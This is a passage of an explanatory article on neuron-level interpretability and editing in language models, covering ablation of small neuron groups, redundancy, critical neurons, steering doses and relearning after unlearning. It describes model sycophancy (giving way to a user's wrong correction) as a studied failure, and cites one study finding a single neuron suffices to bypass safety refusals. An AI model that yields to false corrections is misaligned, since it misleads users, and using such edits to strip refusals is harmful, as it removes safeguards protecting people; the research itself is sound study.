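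The fourth step lets a group pass based on only part of its range of layers. If its neurons lie in ten layers, for example, the researchers also test shorter stretches of those layers. They exclude 17 "always on" neurons from the groups because these neurons ranked in the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts. The researchers keep these neurons active during the sufficiency test.

A gradient-based score can miss neurons when the output has saturated, meaning that the model gives one answer nearly all the probability. Using the top five neurons in each layer avoids part of this problem, because saturation shrinks the gradients for all neurons together and leaves their order on that prompt largely unchanged. As a check, the researchers compared their scores with 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of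 the 28 on ordinary sums. They also included 14 of the 15 that the earlier work had linked to questions about weekdays.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One of the groups makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an", so the group is specific to the article. To measure how often the group matters when "an" appears, Shilov and colleagues drew another 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group passed on them, and focused on its six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

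| Edit | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all the neurons in the six layers, except four that are always on | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep the six and the four, and remove the rest of those layers | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word had an average probability of 0.57 before the edits, so a drop of 0.42 is most of that probability. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The third row is more surprising because all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers were off.

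Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in their layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons push the model towards the wrong words once the six no longer outweigh them, but zeroing tens of thousands of neurons changes so much that other explanations are possible.

On a minority of prompts, removing the six neurons had hardly any effect. These include common expressions such as "to give you an", which the model can complete with "example" from the phrase alone. An edit meant to eliminate the rule would therefore leave the model still appearing to follow it in such phrases.

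### What happens when one of the six is missing

Shilov and colleagues next took 100 prompts on which the group passed its tests and tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the six neurons. They had already ablated the rest of the six layers, apart from the four always-on neurons. The results therefore show how far the six can replace one another when they are almost alone in their layers. Removing one of them from an otherwise intact model could have a different effect.

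| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has by far the largest effect on its own. Adding it to an empty group lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, about as far as adding four of the others does. Yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. All six neurons would have leave-one-out scores close to zero, even though the behaviour collapses without the group.

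Some pairs of neurons preserve the behaviour much better than others, so the neurons aren't interchangeable. The researchers call this arrangement "redundant voting", in which neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

This pattern can arise even if no neuron duplicates or compensates for another. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to the score of vowel-initial words, and without them these words would score 5 below the alternatives. With all six, they score 12 − 5 = 7 above the alternatives, and each neuron removed lowers this lead by 2.

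| Neurons removed | Gap in scores | Probability of a vowel-initial word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 6 | −5 | 0.007 | 5.0 |

Removing the first neuron barely changes the output and removing the last changes it greatly, although all six contribute equally. The probability starts so close to 1 that the gap can shrink a good deal before the model's predictions change. The measured divergences follow roughly the same pattern. The example also suggests how a gradient-based score could find neurons with almost no leave-one-out effect, since each neuron still has a nonzero slope, whereas both slopes were exactly zero in the saturated "either" network.

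KL divergence can't distinguish this explanation from true duplication, but recording the gap in scores after each removal would help. If removing each neuron reduced the gap by that neuron's own share, the model would have more support for the right word than it needed. If the gap stayed the same until several neurons were gone, they would be backing each other up. In both cases removing one neuron leaves the rule in place, so the practical result for an editor is similar.

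### A copying group that depends on one neuron

The same test gave a very different result for a group of seven neurons, in four layers between 23 and 27, that copies names from earlier in the text. In one prompt, malware is disguised as a file called Delta.exe, and the text later advises the reader to check the file. The intact model continues with "Delta" with near certainty. Without the seven neurons, it continues with "location" instead.

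Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If a model was certain of a word, a divergence of 7.37 means that the word's probability has fallen to about one in 1,600. The other six neurons couldn't make up for the loss.

This is the study's clearest case of one neuron being necessary, but it has the same limitation as the "an" result. The researchers had ablated the other neurons in the four layers, including any that might have compensated for its loss in an intact model. The result also doesn't show that the layer-23 neuron can copy the name by itself. An attention head may first have to find the name in the earlier text, and Shilov and colleagues didn't test how the group interacts with attention heads.

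Despite their differences, both groups are necessary and sufficient within their layers in the main tests. An editor can therefore learn whether a group has a critical member only by removing its members separately and in combination. Six neurons have 64 subsets, but a group of 42 neurons that supports multiplication has more than four trillion, so testing every subset is impossible for larger groups.

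### How much of the model's behaviour these groups explain

Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on another ten million prompts, or about nine million after removing duplicates. On 10.3% of the deduplicated prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% if a single group has to account for four layers at once, and to 3.3% for twelve layers. Groups of at most 16 neurons account for at least one layer on about 6.7% of prompts, compared with 10.3% for groups of any size.

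For comparison, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a separate run with one million prompts, the real groups covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled groups covered 2.91%. The gap shows that it matters which neurons are grouped together, but the shuffled groups still covered almost a third as many prompts as the real ones. One possible reason is that a shuffled group can pass in a single layer if it happens to include the one neuron that matters there.

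How neurons were scored also made a large difference. Ranking them by the size of their write reduced coverage to 2.74%, slightly lower than with shuffled groups. Within a layer, this ranking gives the same order as the score behind H-Neurons.

About 90% of prompts remain unexplained. On some, the model may use too many neurons for any small group to suffice. On others, the search may have missed a group because relevant prompts were too rare, the gradient didn't pick out the right neurons, or the algorithm split up neurons that belong together. At each setting, the algorithm could place a neuron in only one group, although a neuron may take part in several behaviours. The researchers also excluded the last two layers. They scored and edited neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so they couldn't find any group in which some neurons process a number early in a sum and others use it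 later.

Nor does "explained" mean that a group accounts for the whole prediction, only for what the feed-forward neurons in certain layers contribute to it.

Most of the groups affect the choice of a single word. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function, classifying 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and 20% as suppressing particular words. For example, removing a pair of neurons in layer 29 that suppresses the word "fractions" raised that word's probability from 0.21 to 0.74 in one prompt. Only 3% of the sorted groups handled grammar, but they accounted for 15% of the prompts that the sorted groups covered. A tendency that shows over a whole conversation, such as giving way to a user's wrong correction, would be hard to find with this method because it examines one next token at a time.

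Another Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models use few neurons at a time on a much wider range of text. The researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations each time they ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Mixtral, is divided into experts. The model's average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single role, or one role with a far larger causal effect than the others.

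However, 7.8% of the neurons in a model of this size is still a large number, and which neurons these are depends on the input. A neuron that is unnecessary for one sentence may be among the strongest for the next, so this result doesn't mean that an editor could permanently delete the other 92%.

### Agreement between subject and verb

Arora and colleagues found a larger group when they studied subject-verb agreement across all of Llama-3.1-8B. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", and "The athletes that the managers like", which should continue with "do". They ranked the neurons on 300 such pairs for each of four types of sentence, then tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. They measured the behaviour as the gap between the scores of the singular and plural verbs.

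They report two scores for each set of neurons. *Faithfulness* is the share of the gap that remains when only the set runs normally and every other feed-forward neuron is fixed at its average activation. *Completeness* is the share that remains when the set is ablated. A perfect set would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so together the scores test whether a set is both sufficient and necessary.

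About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Both groups are a tiny fraction of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, but much larger than the group of nine that Shilov and colleagues list for choosing "is" or "are" after "there".

The two counts come from different tests. Arora and colleagues ablated neurons throughout the model, so their set had to replace the feed-forward neurons of all 32 layers. They also did this at every position in the sentence, and counted a neuron twice if it mattered at two words. Shilov and colleagues needed to explain only the layers that contained their group, and only at the last word. A behaviour can therefore involve six neurons by one definition and hundreds by another.

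The number of neurons needed also depends on how they are ranked. Arora and colleagues needed more neurons to reach the same scores when they ranked them with Integrated Gradients than with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations before computing gradients. If a ranking puts unimportant neurons near the top, an experimenter has to include more neurons to capture the whole behaviour, which makes it look more spread out than it is.

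In the same paper, Arora and colleagues describe a case where one neuron was often enough. They asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They picked a neuron in layer 23 that seemed to be involved in naming capitals and multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2. For more than half of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

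Here the model works out the state as a step toward finding the capital, so both are available as answers. A single neuron may be enough to change which one the model gives. This result is not evidence that the neuron stores the capitals, and the capital was still the top answer in the remaining questions.

They also rescaled whole clusters of neurons for the Dallas question, with factors from −4 to 4. Suppressing the cluster for "Texas" made the model name the capital of a different state, but rescaling the six neurons they had labelled "state" didn't change the top answer. Neurons with high attribution scores and fitting descriptions can therefore have too little influence, even as a group, to change the output.

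*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal, a behaviour that concerns the whole response, also depends on individual neurons in seven open models.

### What separates the two kinds of case

Several features could determine whether one neuron is enough. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Feature | One neuron is more likely to be enough when | Status |
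|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | No other neuron can supply the missing signal | Tested, for a few groups in mostly ablated layers |
| Distance from a change | Two answers have similar scores | Partly tested |
| Kind of edit | The editor adds or reverses a signal instead of removing it | Supported by separate cases, not by a direct comparison |
| Arrangement | The neurons carry out successive steps | Conjectured |
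| Frequency and precision | The model needs the computation often and needs an exact answer | Conjectured, and only for small groups in general |

The evidence on substitutes is the most direct, because Shilov and colleagues varied only which members of a group were switched on. It would be stronger if they had also removed the same members from the intact model. The main evidence for the second feature is Yavuz's tentative contrast between questions with small and large score gaps.

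The kind of edit matters because a single neuron can add a signal even if removing it would leave enough of that signal from other sources. Switching on the "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large restored half of the gap. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly found that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training. Even reversing a neuron's signal isn't always enough to change the behaviour, though. The models that Ahmad and colleagues studied still favoured the right answer on average with their one or two core neurons reversed. Comparing these edits directly would require removing, reversing and amplifying the same neuron for the same behaviour.

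How the neurons in a group are arranged could explain why "an" and copying gave such different results. Shilov and colleagues expect that some groups are circuits whose neurons perform successive steps, while others repeatedly push the model in the same direction. A circuit would behave like the "both" network, and a group that repeats the same push would behave more like the "either" network. The critical copying neuron is in the earliest of its group's four layers, which would fit a circuit in which later neurons rely on it, but the subset tests don't show whether they do.

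The last feature comes from a speculation by Shilov and colleagues about why small groups exist. Reserving neurons for one task uses capacity, but this may be worthwhile for computations that are constantly needed and must be exact, such as closing a bracket or choosing a verb form. Keeping these computations in a few neurons might protect them from interference. But a search for neurons that repeatedly matter together will find frequent behaviours more easily, so the same pattern could appear even if rare behaviours had groups just as small. Researchers could test this by training small models on texts that differ only in how often a rule applies, then counting the neurons each model needs for it.

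## What else does an edit to a few neurons damage?

Editing a few neurons to remove one behaviour can damage others, because a single neuron can take part in several. Even a neuron with only one function may help in one situation and do harm in another, so removing it can also remove the help. Testing only the target behaviour won't reveal damage elsewhere in the model.

### Two features that share a neuron

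A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features of the input, such as Korean text and lists of ingredients. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activations across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. This can work well because few features are present at once, so they rarely interfere.

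Suppose neurons A and B represent two features. Feature X, which the editor wants to remove, gives them activations of (1, 0), and feature Y gives them (0.6, 0.8). Later layers detect each feature by taking the dot product of the neurons' activations with that feature's pattern, and the feature counts as present if the result is at least 0.8.

| Features present | A, B | Reading of X | Reading of Y | Reading of X with A at zero | Reading of Y with A at zero |
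|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| X and Y | 1.6, 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.64 |

Setting A to zero removes X completely. It also weakens the reading of Y from 1 to 0.64, so later layers no longer detect Y, even though B still signals it. Lowering the detection threshold to 0.6 would prevent this, but in the intact network X alone would then be detected as Y.

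Setting A to 0.75 times B, instead of to zero, would spare Y. Y would still produce (0.6, 0.8), while X alone would produce (0, 0). But this works only because there are no more features than neurons. If a third feature Z had its own pattern across A and B, any linear edit that preserved the patterns of both Y and Z would preserve every possible pair of activations, including those for X. With true superposition, therefore, a fixed linear edit to the activations can't remove X without damaging another feature.

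### An edit that removed sycophancy and correction together

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, describe an edit that stopped a model from giving way to its user but also made it worse at correcting the user. To find the neurons, they ran the model on pairs of prompts, one with a false claim (such as "The capital of France is London, right?") and one with a true claim. They scored each neuron by

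$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n, \qquad c_n = d \cdot w_n.$$

Here $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts, $w_n$ is its write vector, and $d$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "No" relative to "Yes". If each unit of activation raises "No" by 0.2 relative to "Yes", and the activation is 5 units higher on the false claim, the neuron scores 1. Neuron C from the earlier example would score zero, because it responds to the cue but writes nothing.

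The method takes little compute because it needs only two runs of the model per pair and no gradients. However, $c_n$ measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so a neuron that affects the output mainly through later layers can get a low score.

The main results come from Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with about 147,000 feed-forward neurons. In one test, after the model answered a factual question correctly, the researchers replied "Are you sure?" and suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the prompt itself contained a false claim from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions.

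| Behaviour | Test size | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way when challenged | 30 questions | 20 neurons set to zero | 36.7% | 0% |
| Correcting a false claim | 200 prompts | 10 neurons set to zero | 51.5% | 0% |
| Correcting a false claim | 200 prompts | 10 neurons doubled | 52% | 88% |

The first result is striking but rests on only 30 questions. The intact model gave way on 11 of them and the edited model on none, but zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

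Liu and colleagues argue that the neurons make the model doubt whatever claim is under discussion. This doubt leads the model to correct a user's misconception, but also to abandon its own correct answer. On this account, the neurons have one function that is useful in the first situation and harmful in the second, so the harm doesn't come from polysemanticity.

If that is right, doubling the neurons' activations should make the model abandon correct answers more often when a user challenges them. The paper doesn't report this test, so the rise from 52% to 88% may have come with more of these errors. It also doesn't report a general benchmark or a comparison with random neurons for the sycophancy edit. The researchers did find that multiplying the activations by five made the output less coherent.

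Some replies after the edit also contradicted themselves. When asked whether London was the capital of France, the model with 10 neurons removed said yes, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that France's capital is Paris. A test based only on the first word would count this reply as agreement, even though the model went on to name the right capital.

An editor who tests neurons one at a time can also miss damage. On 16 prompts with false claims, the model made one fewer correction without the first neuron, two fewer without the second, and five fewer without both. Each neuron may have partly compensated for the loss of the other, or removing one may have left some answers close to changing.

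### Why the results differed between model families

Liu and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search on nine models. Removing 200 neurons reduced the gap between the scores of "No" and "Yes" by 48% to 81% in five Qwen models, 58% in Gemma-2-9B, 30% and 41% in two Llama models, and only 5% in SmolLM3-3B. The smaller Llama model, whose gap shrank by 30%, still corrected all 16 false claims, apparently because its preference for "No" was strong enough to withstand the reduction.

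They propose that this approach works only if two conditions hold. First, training on human feedback must have taught the model to resist a tendency it learned from ordinary text, such as agreeing with the user. Second, that resistance must come mainly from feed-forward neurons rather than attention. In Qwen3-4B, the method also found high-scoring neurons for six other behaviours, including factual recall and writing code, but removing them had no effect on those behaviours.

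To check the second condition, the researchers compare what the last feed-forward layer adds to the gap with what was already in the residual stream:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|d \cdot f|}{|d \cdot h|},$$

where $f$ is the layer's output and $h$ is the stream that enters it. If the layer contributes 2 to the gap and the stream already contains 5, the ratio is 0.4. A low ratio means that earlier parts of the network have largely settled the answer. For sycophancy, this explains the results only loosely. Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest ratio of the five Qwen models, 0.23, but its gap fell by 69%, the same as in Qwen3.5-2B, whose ratio was 0.34.

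Gemma models normalise a feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a neuron's write vector does not give its true effect. Without a correction, the method wrongly selects neurons in Gemma's early layers.

Liu and colleagues listed SmolLM3's neurons for sycophancy, tool use and writing code. Neurons that appeared on more than one list took up 22% of the places. Removing all 26 of these shared neurons changed none of the three behaviours. The researchers conclude that shared neurons contribute only weakly and that the behaviours depend mainly on dedicated neurons. But removing 200 sycophancy neurons hardly affected the model either, so SmolLM3 is a poor test of whether editing shared neurons does damage, at least for sycophancy.

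### A handful of neurons that disable the whole model

Some edits do far more damage than the loss of one related skill. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would wreck a model. They used two steps:

1. Add random noise to the input 100 times, and rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average.
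2. Set neurons to zero one after another, starting at the top of the ranking, until perplexity on a short text is at least ten times its original value.

The table shows the result for three large models on a sample of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,000 |
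| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,000 |

All three models then scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and following instructions. Guessing would give 25% on a test with four possible answers, so a score of zero means that the model gave no readable answers. When asked for the capital of France, the edited Llama model produced a row of backslashes. The zeros therefore don't show that the neurons store knowledge of each subject.

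The critical units may each be one coordinate of a layer's output rather than a neuron in the usual sense, because most of them belong to the matrix that holds the feed-forward write vectors. The paper also counts 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, while a model of that size has only a few million feed-forward neurons.

As a control, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 random neurons from each of the three models, averaging over ten draws, and perplexity rose only gradually. Removing neurons chosen by the size of their activations or gradients also did much less damage than removing the critical sets. In smaller models, they removed random units from attention and from the matrices that hold the reading vectors. Removing ten units made almost no difference, but removing 1,000 sometimes did considerable harm. Most of the critical units were in other matrices, so these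 smaller-model controls don't show how much damage removing random units from those matrices would do.

### Redundant almost everywhere, fragile at a few points

A network can keep working after losing many random neurons but fail after losing three particular ones, because random removals almost never include all three. In a network with 2.3 million neurons, a random set of 1,000 would include three given neurons about once in 12 billion draws. Random ablation is therefore a good measure of how much most neurons matter, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a small critical set exists.

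The critical neurons are themselves redundant. In Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues found four of them and tried removing every subset.

| Critical neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1.6 million |

In the table, any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the model working. This fits the "either" network better than Qin and colleagues' description of a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others. An editor who checked each neuron separately could still destroy the model by removing all four together.

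It is less clear what these neurons do, but the size of their activations seems to matter more than the sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the seven critical activations raised perplexity from 5.5 to 6.1, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing their signs raised it only to 26. If the neurons carried a signal whose sign mattered, reversing it should have done more harm than removing it. The result would make sense if the neurons kept the residual stream at its usual length.

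*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the perturbation-probing paper, supports this reading. It studies *super weights*, single weights whose removal also ruins a model, and reports that a super weight accounts for 95% to 99% of the length of the residual stream at the first token. Removing it changes the scale that other parts of the network rely on. Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons aren't just outliers of scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That result rules out rounding errors, but neurons that set the scale would produce it too.

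### How strong can an edit be before the text breaks down?

Amplifying a neuron can also garble a model's output. Liu asks when a change to one neuron alters a behaviour before it reaches that point. The experiment adds a multiple $t$ of the neuron's write vector $v$ to the residual stream $r$. Later layers rescale the stream before reading it, so what matters is how far the addition turns it towards $v$. If $v$ is at right angles to $r$, as it nearly is for most neurons, then

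$$B = \frac{\|r\|}{\|v\|}, \qquad g = \frac{t}{B}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the new stream and $v$. Liu calls $B$ the *coherence budget*. It is the dose at which the neuron writes a vector as long as the stream itself. If the stream has length 50 and the write vector has length 2, the budget is 25. A dose of 10 then gives $g = 0.4$ and a cosine of 0.37.

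As the dose grows, the cosine may pass a *trigger*, where the behaviour changes, and a *ceiling*, where the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical. The edit is usable only if the cosine reaches the trigger before the ceiling. The range between the two is the *control window*.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply two numbers when the prompt asks it to add them. The change begins at a cosine of about 0.3, and the ceiling is near 0.84, so usable doses range from about 0.3 to 1.5 budgets. The range is almost the same for a neuron in Qwen3-4B that makes the model answer English prompts in Chinese.

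These effects depend on which neuron is edited, not just on the size of the addition. For each of the two neurons, Liu tested ten random neurons from the same layer with similar budgets. None changed the behaviour at any dose, and the model still added correctly or wrote fluent English.

Most models collapsed at 1.4 to 1.8 budgets, but Gemma-3-4B collapsed at 0.31, or a cosine of about 0.3. Nearly all the length of its residual stream lies along one dimension, which may be why a comparatively small addition overwhelms everything else. Gemma also normalises the feed-forward output, so raising a single neuron's activation could move the cosine only to 0.19, however high the activation went. Amplifying one neuron in Gemma neither changed the behaviour nor garbled the text.

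As Liu acknowledges, the rule that control requires the trigger to come before the ceiling is close to true by definition. It becomes useful if an editor can predict the two points. For 15 neurons not used to develop the account, predictions of the ceiling from the weights and one run on ordinary text missed by 0.14 on average. No comparable calculation exists for the trigger, so the editor has to find it by trying different doses. Forecasts of whether a window existed were right for 11 of the 15 neurons, while always guessing "yes" would have been right for 10. The account is therefore more useful for choosing safe doses than for choosing neurons.

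Experiments that use one fixed dose can also disagree because their budgets differ. A dose of 20 is harmless if the budget is 100 and destructive if it is 5. The sycophancy edit also seems to have had a limited useful range, since doubling the neurons improved correction but multiplying them by five made the output less coherent.

### What a fair test of harm must measure

The most informative checks test behaviours that probably rely on the same neurons. For a sycophancy edit, these include correcting a user's false claim and accepting a correction when the user is right. The user was always wrong in Liu and colleagues' challenges, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score. A better test would also include cases where the model's first answer is wrong and the user offers the right one.

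General benchmarks can reveal damage that nobody expected, but they need enough questions. Suppose that on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, an edit makes 30 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, a net loss of one percentage point. The standard error of that loss is about 0.7 points, so it could easily be chance. With 200 questions and the same rates of change, the standard error is 1.6 points. Reporting the changes in both directions helps, because the average can stay the same even when many answers change.

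The measured damage also depends on the scoring rule. One of the benchmarks that Qin and colleagues used counted only replies with the exact wording "The answer is" and a letter, so a model that had lost this format but kept its knowledge would have scored zero. Their test of mathematical reasoning was scored on signs such as step-by-step wording, not on whether the answer was correct, so fluent nonsense could pass.

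Fluency needs to be measured separately. Perplexity on ordinary text shows whether an edit has disturbed prediction in general, but tests should also have the edited model write complete replies. Liu measures collapse mainly by the share of distinct word pairs in a reply, which detects repetition but not fluent false statements. Tests that generate only a few tokens can also miss an edit's effects. For example, the neuron that turned addition into multiplication never changed the output within the first six tokens, and the product first appeared at the eighth.

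Finally, the same tests should include random edits that match the real one in the number of neurons, their layers and the size of the change. Most neurons write very little on most inputs, so removing random ones may look harmless only because it is a smaller edit. Matching the coherence budget, as Liu did, makes the comparison fairer. It also makes sense to adjust the strength of two methods until both reduce the target behaviour equally before comparing their damage, since the weaker edit will otherwise often look safer simply because it does less.

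### Directions and learned features

If features spread across several neurons, a single neuron may be the wrong thing to edit. One alternative is to change the activations along a *direction*, a fixed combination of many coordinates, but this can still damage other features. In the two-feature example, the pattern for X points along A, so removing X's direction is the same as setting A to zero and damages Y just as much.

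Liu and colleagues found that removing up to 200 neurons never made Qwen3-4B answer English prompts in Chinese, but adding a direction that favours Chinese characters over English words did so on 99.1% of 580 prompts when applied at layer 20. Adding the direction at earlier layers damaged the model's answers. At layer 12, when asked for the capital of France, the model replied, partly in Chinese, that the capital of Belgium is Brussels. At the first layer, it produced gibberish. The method worked in only 3 of 19 models.

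A more recent comparison favours editing neurons. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjusted which neurons to change and by how much, accounting for interactions across layers. Changing fewer than 0.1% of neurons made three models perform 12 tasks better than adding a direction to the whole residual stream did. In a model with 450,000 neurons, 0.1% is still 450. This result is about performance on the chosen tasks, and changing fewer neurons doesn't necessarily do less damage elsewhere, as with the critical neurons.

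Another option is to train an auxiliary network that describes the activations in terms of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, X and Y would then be separate features that an editor could change independently. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that such a network only approximates the original computation and has a different form. This makes it hard to work out which of the model's own weights to change, or how the edited model will behave on unfamiliar text.

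### Editing components of the weights

Braun and colleagues instead split the weights themselves into components. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Here $v_c$ is what component $c$ reads and $u_c$ is what it writes. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so overlapping features can have their own components. In the two-feature example, an editor could delete only the component that a later layer uses to read X. A and B would keep their activations, and the reading of Y would stay at 1.

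Training pushes the components to meet two main conditions. Only a few should be necessary for any given input, and switching off the rest, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. The method enforces the second condition by searching for the combinations that change the output most. This is a much stricter test than removing all the unnecessary components together, which can miss two components that cancel each other, like the balanced copies.

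The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing one component reduced this to 0.158, removing another reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing marks. The model still tended to predict a closing mark but no longer favoured the angle bracket, so the edit was fairly specific, at least on this prompt.

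Components still have some of the same problems. One is active on words about women, but also in other contexts, including scientific text. Removing another, in the last attention layer, essentially destroyed the bracket prediction. The researchers suspect that this component sets the typical size of activations, as the critical neurons may also do.

A small set of components can also misrepresent what the model needs. For the text "The princess lost", six components were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. But when the researchers ablated the other components in the most damaging way, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 components kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of test. An editor who kept only the six, or assumed the rest were safe to change, could easily break the prediction.

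Braun and colleagues also rewrote the part of the model that predicts emoticons, as a proof of concept. To find out whether editing weight components does less damage than editing neurons in larger models, researchers will need to compare edits of each kind that produce the same change in behaviour.

Even perfectly separating the features might not fix the sycophancy edit. If one computation lowers the model's confidence in both a user's false claim and its own correct answer, removing it will affect both, whatever unit the editor chooses. The edit would have to apply only in certain situations, such as when a user challenges an answer the model has already given.

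## Does a behaviour stay removed after further training?

An edit can stop a behaviour by removing the information behind it, or by leaving that information in the network but cutting it off from the output. Tests of the edited model can give the same results in both cases. Further training can reveal the difference, because a network that still has the information may need only a small change to use it again. The difference matters in practice because developers often *fine-tune* a model (train it further on a smaller set of chosen data) after editing it.

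### A short route back

Suppose neurons A and B from the two-neuron networks have outgoing weights of 0.8 and 0.3, and the output fires if the weighted sum is at least 1. With the cue present, the intact sum is 1.1. Removing A reduces it to 0.3, so the behaviour stops, but B still activates when the cue is present. Training can therefore restore the behaviour just by raising B's weight from 0.3 to 1. If each example with the cue raises the weight by 0.1, seven examples are enough. Examples without the cue don't change the weight, because gradient descent changes an outgoing weight in proportion to the neuron's activation, and B's activation is 0 without the cue.

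If no surviving neuron responded to the cue, raising outgoing weights would make the output fire at the wrong times. The network would first have to learn a new reading vector that detects the cue. Correlated neurons can therefore make relearning quick even when they are too weak to preserve the behaviour on their own. Relearning differs from self-repair, in which the weights stay the same.

Researchers can test whether information survives in a model by retraining it without giving it the test answers. If the answers come back, the model probably still had them. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains models on 10% or 30% of the facts they were meant to forget, then tests them on the rest. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains on paragraphs about the forgotten topic that leave out the answers to the test questions. With two methods for suppressing knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, recovery levelled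 off by the second pass through these paragraphs.

Testing the edited model alone can't predict whether a behaviour will stay removed after further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models with almost identical accuracy on the forgotten material and finds that some consistently regain less of it than others.

Slow recovery can also be a sign of general damage to the model rather than durable removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two whose general behaviour was largely intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Others regained little because the edit had severely damaged the whole model. A fair test of durability therefore also has to check the model's other capabilities.

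### Pruning the neurons for place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran the best-known experiment on relearning after neuron removal, reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. To find the neurons for places, they ranked each model's neurons by the difference between their average activation on place names and on other words. They then set the weights of the top half of the neurons to zero and retrained each model on the same task.

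The table shows the results for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The F1 score combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. The figures for place names come from a single run.

| Stage | F1, all names | F1, place names |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.941 |
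| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.955 |

The recovery is nearly complete, but the original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so these figures don't show that the pruned model relearned the task faster than an ordinary pretrained model would learn it. The pruning also wasn't specific to places, since it destroyed the model's ability to label names of any kind.

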